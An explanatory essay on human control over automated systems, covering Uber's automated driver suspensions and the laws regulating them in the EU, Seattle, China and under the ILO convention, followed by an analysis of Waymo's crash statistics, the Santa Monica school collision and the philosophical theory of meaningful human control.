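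Uber disputes part of this. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, saying it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But that number excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud and covers only one year of about five. To show that it did little harm, Uber would also need to publish the number of fraud suspensions, how long they lasted and how many were mistaken.

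Uber has appealed. The authority says the company has since stopped the practice, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). In March 2025, the authority published draft guidance requiring reviewers to have real power to overrule the software and to use that power when a case warrants it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that, under the proposal, a company could fully automate a decision even where a person could have made it. That could make it easier for Uber to argue that automated suspensions are necessary for its contracts with drivers.

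### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) in October 2024. The directive makes it easier for people who work through apps to claim employee status, but most of its rules on algorithms also protect self-employed drivers. These rules cover decisions that software makes or supports, so a company can't avoid them by having an employee sign off on the result.

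Under Article 9, platforms must tell workers what kinds of decisions their systems make, which main factors the systems consider and how important each one is, including how a driver's own behaviour affects the result. Platforms must also disclose the grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment. *From gig to guarantee*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists data that automated systems are banned from processing, such as workers' emotional state and private conversations.

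Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate how these decisions affect workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. The staff who oversee the systems must have training and the authority to override them, and the platform can't punish them for using that authority. Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or end a driver's account, or to do anything else that would harm the driver as much.

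Article 11 covers what happens next. Suppose a platform suspends a driver on a Monday.

1. She must receive written reasons by the end of that day.
2. She can discuss the decision with a contact person at the platform, who must have the authority to do this.
3. If she requests a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned reply in writing.
4. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must put it right, or compensate her if it can't.

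This is much better than a message containing only the word "fraud". But the directive doesn't require advance notice, so she may earn nothing during those two weeks. It also makes no exception for brief suspensions, so a platform needs someone on duty at night to act on a report of assault. That seems reasonable for a company of Uber's size. The duty officer could suspend the driver within minutes and leave the full investigation to a colleague.

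The two-yearly evaluation depends on workers having representatives, and many drivers have none. According to Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive*, Germany's Federal Labour Court held in January 2026 that a delivery area run purely through an app can't have its own works council. They expect many companies in Ireland to inform workers directly, which is allowed where no representatives exist. A driver who gets a notice that the software has changed is in a poor position to question it.

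### Which countries met the deadline?

A directive binds governments, and workers normally cannot rely on it against a private company until their government writes it into national law. The deadline was 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to a count by the news site EUobserver reported in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

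Days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had counted three countries, leaving out Lithuania, and reported that eight, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. The Commission can now take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late with a directive on whistle-blowers. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reported that Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, found the delay neither surprising nor dramatic, particularly in countries with elections. She was more worried that Czechia might use the new law to weaken labour protections in other industries.

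Meeting the deadline doesn't guarantee strong protection. Estonia chose a minimal version of the rules, which pleased the Estonian ride-hailing company Bolt because its drivers could remain independent contractors. dv.ee's *Платформы довольны* (2026) reports that the bill, as it stood in July, would give drivers a right to know how algorithms affect their tasks and pay, and would require a person to take part in decisions to block accounts or restrict payments. "Take part" is an official's paraphrase. If companies treat taking part as enough, the problem in the Amsterdam case could recur. People took part there too, but Uber couldn't show that they had influenced anything.

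Estonia's economy minister, Erkki Keldo, described a stricter aim in ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* (2026). He said platforms would bear the burden of proof when they block someone, and that an algorithm must not be able to take away a person's livelihood.

### Seattle, China and a global treaty

Seattle's deactivation ordinance, in force since January 2025, requires app companies to give workers 14 days' notice before most deactivations, provide the records behind the decision and have a person review it. Companies can still deactivate a worker immediately for egregious misconduct. Workers can therefore contest most decisions while still earning, which the EU directive doesn't guarantee. Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart challenged the ordinance in federal court, partly on free-speech grounds. A judge declined to block it while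 the case continued, and the companies appealed.

The ordinance protects food couriers and similar workers but not people who drive passengers. Washington State took over regulating ride-hailing drivers from its cities under a 2022 law, which set up a resource centre that helps drivers with appeals. Drivers with an experienced representative should be better able to tell an unusual case from a common software error, because the representative sees many files.

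China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies that use algorithms to assign work to protect workers' pay and rest. The companies must also improve the software that allocates orders and sets pay, working hours, rewards and penalties. The rules therefore cover the design of the dispatch system itself, although "improve" is a vague duty for a regulator to enforce. China's privacy law also gives individuals a right much like Article 22. A person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them, and can refuse a decision made by software alone.

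The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, finished two years of negotiations on platform work in June 2026. Delegates adopted Convention No. 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) reports that the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it and those of Britain and India abstained.

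The final text of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) lets workers request a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm their working arrangements and access to work. They can also request a review, "as appropriate", if a platform withholds money it owes them or suspends, deactivates or dismisses them. Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement", which each country can interpret for itself. The digital policy commentary site Bot Populi points out that platforms don't have to disclose what part people play in their supposedly automated decisions. A driver may therefore find it hard to tell whether anyone really reviewed her case.

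The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and takes effect a year after the second ratification. It can't apply anywhere before mid-2027.

### Do reviewers overrule the software?

All of these rules assume that a person will catch at least some of the software's mistakes. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After examining many such policies, he argues that people generally can't do the oversight expected of them. He also argues that requiring oversight can make things worse, because it gives officials a reason to adopt a faulty system and lets them blame the overseer when it fails. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

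Experiments support much of his first point. In a 1999 simulated flight task by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people using a computer aid often followed its wrong advice even though their other instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias. It is related to the complacency that leads drivers to stop watching the road, but a reviewer can defer to software even while reading the file attentively.

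People don't always defer to software. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania whose software had shown some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They couldn't see the fault, but they had other information about each family. This is encouraging for drivers if reviewers have comparable information. A risk team that sees only the software's summary has little basis for disagreeing with it.

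Adding a second reviewer, as Uber did, helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each independently approved 30% of wrong flags, both would approve only 9%. Two colleagues reading the same summary will probably make many of the same errors, so the share both approve could be close to 30%.

A company's overall statistics may hide reviewers' deference to the software. Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and is right about 900 of them. A reviewer who approves every flag is right 90% of the time but clears none of the 100 innocent drivers. A low rate of overturned decisions doesn't prove deference either, since the software may be accurate. To test for deference, a platform could secretly add 50 flagged drivers to the reviewers' queue who it knows are innocent. If the reviewers confirmed fraud in 45 of those cases, their review would be close to useless. Regulators could require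 this test and publish the results, which would be a practical form of the evidence Green wants.

Green wrote about governments, which people can vote out. A driver has less influence over Uber's choice of software, so there is, if anything, a stronger case for making a company prove that its reviewers are effective.

### Who can question matches, pay and bonuses?

Most of these rules deal best with account closures. They differ much more on the decisions that shape an ordinary working day.

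| Rule | Ride offers | Pay and bonuses | Suspension or closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as applied in Amsterdam | Covered if fully automated | Upfront fares covered if fully automated | Covered if fully automated |
| EU directive, decision by a person | Only if as harmful as a suspension | Only if as harmful as a suspension | Required |
| EU directive, explanation and review | On request | On request | Written reasons at once, review on request |
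| ILO convention | Explanation of significant harmful decisions | Review if the platform withholds money due | Explanation and review |
| Seattle's deactivation ordinance | Not covered | Not covered | Notice, records and human review |
| China's algorithm rules | Duty to improve the software | Duty to improve the software | General duty covering penalties |

A collective action in the Netherlands would apply Article 22 much more widely to matching and pay. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, argues that Uber breaks the law whenever its software sets a driver's pay or assigns a ride with no person involved. The foundation wants Uber to stop, delete the personal data it used to train its models and compensate drivers in seven countries. The Amsterdam rulings help its case, because the court treated matching and upfront pricing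 as significant automated decisions. But the drivers in those cases wanted information, and a judge may be more reluctant to order Uber to stop.

The foundation hired the economics consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' losses. In its provisional report, Oxera estimated that 48% of the Dutch drivers in the data ended up earning less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year, as did 66.7% of the British drivers, who lost an average of £5,337. These estimates were commissioned by one side of the dispute. They also imply that just over half of the Dutch drivers didn't lose, so a ban on automated pay-setting might leave some of them worse off.

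People could not approve every match. Checking Uber's roughly 300 million weekly trips at 10 seconds each would take more than 800,000 hours, or over 20,000 people working 40 hours a week. Riders would also wait longer, and the check would rarely change anything, because a reviewer looking at one match could see little more than whether another driver was closer.

The complaints that matter most to drivers are about patterns, such as whether the software sends worse offers to people who often decline. An explanation of one offer can't show this, but pooled records like those in the Oxford study might. The directive's requirement for an evaluation every two years is the EU rule best suited to such questions, because the evaluation covers the effects of many decisions together. Its main weakness is that the platform carries it out itself, so drivers' representatives will need access to the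 underlying data and probably an expert to analyse it.

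## When does human control make a difference?

If software drives more safely than the people who supervise it, giving those supervisors more control could cause more crashes. A safety driver who brakes hard for a shadow might cause a rear-end collision that the software would have avoided. This objection is strongest for Waymo, which has the best evidence. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often other companies' cars crash.

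### How often Waymo's cars crash

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% below the 3.77 it estimates for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less frequent, at about 3 instead of 58.

Two peer-reviewed papers by Waymo staff used a similar method on less driving. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles, sorted the crashes into 11 types, and found the largest reduction at junctions. In the latest figures, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at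 junctions, where its benchmark predicts 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, which make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. It had 88 of these, where the benchmark predicts 169.

In most rear-end collisions, the other driver hits the automated car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that driverless cars hit someone from behind about 12 times for every 100 times that someone hits them, among crashes above a severity threshold. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking by a driverless car could cause such collisions, but there is no sign that Waymo's cars are rear-ended more often per mile than human drivers are.

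### The human benchmark

To estimate how often human drivers would have crashed, Waymo uses police crash records and mileage from the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and counts only passenger vehicles. It also raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report to the police.

Waymo then adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, so they average 3 overall. If robotaxis do three-quarters of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5, because that is what human drivers would average on the same mix of streets. Waymo can't yet adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

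Researchers at IIHS checked the result by a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The study is still a preprint, but the researchers don't work for Waymo.

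| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars, by Waymo's count | Human drivers, by Waymo's estimate | Waymo cars, by IIHS's count | Human drivers, by IIHS's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |

In Phoenix, the correction for unreported crashes is enough to explain why Waymo's human benchmark is higher than the institute's. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than five times as high, and the correction explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, since the institute used the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets its cars use most. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but its overall result depends heavily on that weighting, because San Francisco accounts for 30% of its miles and 54% of the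 injury crashes its benchmark predicts. In the other four areas together, the reduction is 73%.

### Deaths, empty cars and other criticisms

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a reliable comparison. The human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would mean about 6 over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Over that distance, cars no safer than those drivers would still have a 6% chance, approximately, of being involved in 2 or fewer.

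Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* makes a weak criticism when it objects that the institute compared 89 Waymo crashes with millions of human ones. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller group, and 64 driverless crashes are enough to put the reduction between 60% and 75% with 95% confidence. The objection does hold for individual cities. The institute found that in Austin, Waymo crashed slightly more often than human drivers, based on only two crashes.

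A better reason for caution is that about half of the Waymos in the institute's driverless crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang compared how often crashes injured somebody and found that empty vehicles explained about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars. Jang's paper is a single-author preprint that used a language model to classify the crashes, though the occupancy figures come from a separate field in the federal reports. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

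By a rough calculation, Waymo's injury rate would still be far below the human benchmark after allowing for these doubts. If all of Waymo's crashes had injured someone as often as crashes of occupied cars do in Jang's data, its injury rate would be about 1.04 per million miles. If Waymo also dropped its correction for unreported crashes, the human benchmark would fall to about 2.56. Waymo's rate would then be 59% lower than the benchmark.

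Waymo goes further when it says that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries, which assumes that people would otherwise have driven every mile its cars drove. But many of those miles were driven empty between fares, and someone using their own car wouldn't have driven them. If people would have driven only 60% of the distance, the number of injury crashes avoided falls from 841 to about 430.

Waymo's method also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. A crash like this wouldn't count if neither vehicle touched the Waymo. Police records treat human drivers the same way, but the rule could still hide a difference if robotaxis stop in awkward places more often than people do.

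A research programme at Hunter College has retracted its July 2026 analysis, which reported that Waymo's cars had more fatal crashes and injuries per mile than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. The researchers withdrew it because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*. A sound comparison with professional drivers would still be useful, but Waymo says no public data would support one.

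None of these results automatically applies to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco, counting even minor crashes. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles, Cruise had about 60, and test cars with safety drivers, from all companies combined, had 15.7. Waymo's driverless cars did about as well as supervised ones, while Cruise's did much worse. However, Cruise had driven well under a million miles, and conditions may have differed.

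### Why Tesla's figures measure something else

Tesla claims that supervised Full Self-Driving is seven times safer than manual driving, which would be an 86% reduction in crash rate, but this figure isn't directly comparable to Waymo's 82% reduction. Tesla's figure depends partly on owners taking over in time and includes highways, where crashes per mile are usually less frequent, while Waymo's covers software driving alone on city streets.

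Tesla could make its robotaxis comparable with Waymo's by publishing their driverless miles by city, along with unredacted crash reports.

### The child in Santa Monica

Judging whether a person would have done better in a particular crash requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Crash rates can't provide that for a single crash.

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger outside a school in Santa Monica, California, then turned, empty, onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the street, passing behind a large SUV. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet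 before the impact, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

Waymo said that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed and doesn't assess the comparison.

The 14 mph figure comes from a computer model that estimates when a sober driver already looking towards the hazard would react and how hard she would brake. In most respects this is a generous picture of a human driver, since many real drivers would have been looking at a phone. Waymo has long preferred demanding comparisons of this kind. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) argues that beating only "drivers at their worst" would prove little.

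However, the comparison takes as given the car's speed and position when the girl appears. Suppose the modelled driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 0.8 g, which is hard braking on a dry road. The impact speed *v* follows from *v*² = *u*² − 2*ad*, where *u* is the speed before braking, *a* is the deceleration and *d* is the distance left for braking. A driver travelling at 17 mph would hit the girl at 14 mph if he first saw her from about 9 metres away.

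| Driver's speed when the girl appears | Result, with the same reaction time and braking |
|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits her at about 8 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops about 1.6 metres short |

The reaction time and braking are assumptions, and the girl would have kept moving in the meantime. But the table shows how much depends on the car's speed before anyone could see her. On the same assumptions, the Waymo began braking only about a quarter of a second before the modelled driver would have. Driving 5 mph slower would have helped more than the software's faster reaction did.

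Even if Waymo's claim is true, a careful driver who saw a queue of parents' cars outside a school might well have slowed to 12 mph before the child appeared. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Police said the girl was away from the crosswalk and its crossing guard, but children often cross elsewhere, and a driver near a school should expect it.

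A safety driver would have had almost no time to help, but someone at Waymo could have helped months earlier by setting a lower speed near schools at drop-off time.

### How a worse driver can still help

A supervisor makes a car safer if she prevents more crashes than she causes, even if she drives worse than the software. Suppose the software alone would have 10 crashes over some distance, and she prevents 4 but causes 1 by taking over when she shouldn't. The total falls to 7, even if she would have had 30 crashes driving by herself. If better software would have only 2 crashes, and she prevents 1 but still causes 1, the total stays at 2.

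Waymo's early testing suggests that its operators prevented some collisions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators at the wheel. Waymo simulated what would have happened if they hadn't taken over, and reported 29 collisions or minor contacts that occurred only in simulation, compared with 18 real ones. The simulations rely on Waymo's assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. They are also weak evidence about today's software, which probably leaves an operator fewer crashes to prevent.

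The crash figures are therefore a good reason not to require a person to watch every Waymo continuously on city streets, but they give little reason to reject other kinds of control. A manager can close a flooded road without having faster reactions than the car. Waymo's cars have also driven into closed freeway lanes despite their low crash rate.

### Tracking and tracing

So far, control has meant being able to change what a car does. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a broader account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) to explain how people could control an autonomous system without directing each of its actions. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where people worried that a machine might kill somebody and nobody would be responsible.

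In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, a person is responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. A habit can be such a process. For example, someone who always stops at red lights without thinking is still in control, provided she would drive on if a police officer waved her through.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for automated systems.

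The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A car that slows near a school because children may run out meets this condition in that situation, even if nobody is monitoring the car. A car that slows only where the map shows a lower speed limit may not respond to the reason for the limit.

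The *tracing* condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others could justifiably hold her responsible for those effects, so a signature on a form isn't enough to meet the condition.

A system can meet one condition without the other. For example, software might meet the tracking condition by responding well to every relevant reason, even if no person understood it well enough to take responsibility for it. In Tempe, tracking failed because Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Tracing was also weak, because the operator who was supposed to take responsibility for the software's driving was not one of the engineers who understood it.

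### Can anyone measure this?

The original conditions don't include a way to test a real system. In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio made tracking more precise by ranking reasons according to how closely they relate to an action. A driver's intention to turn left now is close to the action, her plan to get home is further away, and society's wish for safe streets is further still. An engineer can then ask which of these reasons a car responds to. A car with driver assistance responds immediately to a turn of the wheel, while a robotaxi responds mostly to plans and general rules.

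Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues proposed scoring the people around an automated vehicle on how involved they are in controlling it, how well they understand it and whether they recognise their responsibility. Each person's lowest score is probably the most useful, because understanding a system perfectly doesn't help someone who can't influence it.

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues later suggested four properties for designers to aim at:

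- The designers state the situations in which the system may morally operate, as well as those in which it technically can.
- People and the system have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's roles.
- Nobody's responsibility exceeds her ability and authority to control the system.
- Clear links connect the system's actions to people who know that they are responsible.

These proposals give an inspector better questions, but the scores still depend on her judgment. Tracking is easier to test by experiment. A company could run the same simulated street twice, with and without children on the pavement, and see whether the car slows down for them. An inspector could test tracing by asking the responsible manager to predict what the cars will do in unfamiliar situations. If the manager predicts no better than an outsider, she doesn't understand the system well enough to answer for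 it.

### Four people with some control

| Role | Does the system respond to the right reasons through this person? | Can this person fairly answer for the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-assistance user | Yes, if she notices the problem in time | Partly, since she may not know the system's limits |
| Remote assistant | Only within the question the car sends | Only for the accuracy of her answer |
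| Fleet manager | Yes, for rules and patterns, but not for sudden hazards | Usually, if she has the data and can pause the service |
| Reviewer of driver deactivations | Yes, if she sees the evidence and can overrule the software | Yes, on the same conditions |

The driver-assistance user has the most immediate control, because pressing the brake pedal overrides the software at once. Her control is weaker on the tracing condition. She accepts responsibility when she turns the system on, but in fog she can't tell what the cameras are failing to detect. The carmaker knows much more about the cameras' limits, so the people there who decided what to tell her should bear part of the responsibility.

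Obeying a remote assistant is different from responding to a reason. In the Austin error, the car followed the assistant's answer exactly. But cars should stop for a school bus because children may be crossing, and the car responded less well to that reason once it accepted her "No". By the tracking condition, the car was under better human control while it waited, because its designers' rule was working.

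The fleet manager probably comes closest to meeting both conditions, even though she is furthest from the steering wheel. She can act on reasons that no single car could detect, such as a run of similar incidents in one week, and she has the information to foresee the next one. If she keeps the cars on freeways after several have entered closed lanes, an investigator can trace the next such incident to her decision. This works only if the company has given that decision to one person, along with the authority to stop a profitable service.

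The two conditions also apply to a dispatch system. Suppose fraud software flags a driver who was only avoiding a closed bridge. The software has detected a pattern, but the reason for suspending a driver is dishonesty, and she wasn't dishonest. A reviewer who sees only a fraud score adds no new reason to the decision. Responsibility for the decision belongs with whoever designed the review, and it would be unfair to hold the reviewer responsible.

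### Is the theory too vague, or too generous?

One objection is that "relevant reasons" could mean almost anything. A passenger wants to arrive on time, a pedestrian wants to cross, and residents want less traffic. When Waymo makes its cars more assertive, the cars respond better to the passenger's reasons and worse to the pedestrian's, and the theory doesn't determine whose reasons should take priority.

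Defenders of the theory of meaningful human control can reply that it was never meant to settle which reasons count. Law and public debate have to do that, and the tracking condition is then used to check whether the system responds to those reasons. Courts use terms like "reasonable care" in much the same way, and these become more precise as cases accumulate. This is a fair reply, but it limits what the theory can do. A company could choose the reasons that suit it, build a car that responds to them perfectly, and claim to have meaningful human control, so someone outside the company has to choose the reasons.

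The other objection concerns responsibility. Hundreds of people work on a robotaxi, and the tracing condition requires that "at least one" of them can answer for it. A company might satisfy this requirement by naming a junior safety officer. Or it might trace a crash to so many engineers, managers and suppliers that each could blame the rest.

The junior officer probably fails the condition, because she is unlikely to understand the whole system. The third property on the list above also rules her out, since her responsibility would exceed her authority. The same property protects an operator who might otherwise become a moral crumple zone. Shared responsibility is harder to deal with, because several people can each deserve some blame for one crash, but a victim needs one party to claim from. The theory doesn't identify that party, but the law can, as Britain's Act does by making one company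 answer for each vehicle. Tracing is still needed, because a company can pay compensation even if nobody in it understood the risk.

No engineer can predict everything a large neural network will do, so if tracing required that, no robotaxi could pass. A more reasonable standard is that somebody knows how often the system fails, in what conditions and with what consequences. An engineer who knows that a car misses one cone layout in 50 can answer for the decision to send it past roadworks, even if she can't predict which layout it will miss next.

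### Preventing harm, assigning responsibility and protecting choices

People who demand human control may want fewer crashes, someone to hold accountable for a crash, or a say in decisions that affect them. An arrangement that provides one of these may not provide the others.

Only the first depends on whether a person improves the result. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, removing the person from the driver's seat can reduce injuries. Studies of whether a person helps should compare the system with and without the person, and should count both the harm the person causes and the harm they prevent.

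Showing that oversight makes someone responsible takes different evidence from showing that it prevents crashes. Naming the manager who approved a software update may not prevent any crashes that week, but it gives an injured person someone to question and gives the manager a reason to check the next update more carefully. But a company can also make someone responsible without giving her any useful control. If a reviewer has 30 seconds to confirm a fraud flag, she takes the blame for errors she had no real chance to catch.

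Control that protects people's choices can be worth having even when the software's choices would be better by some measure. A passenger may want to get out early because a street looks unsafe to her, or take a slower route past the sea. A driver may decline a well-paid trip because it would make her late to collect her son. The dispatch system has no information about her son, and she shouldn't have to provide it. These choices have limits, since a passenger can't reasonably tell a robotaxi to speed past a school. But where the risk falls mainly on the person choosing, a lower crash rate isn't enough reason to take the choice away.
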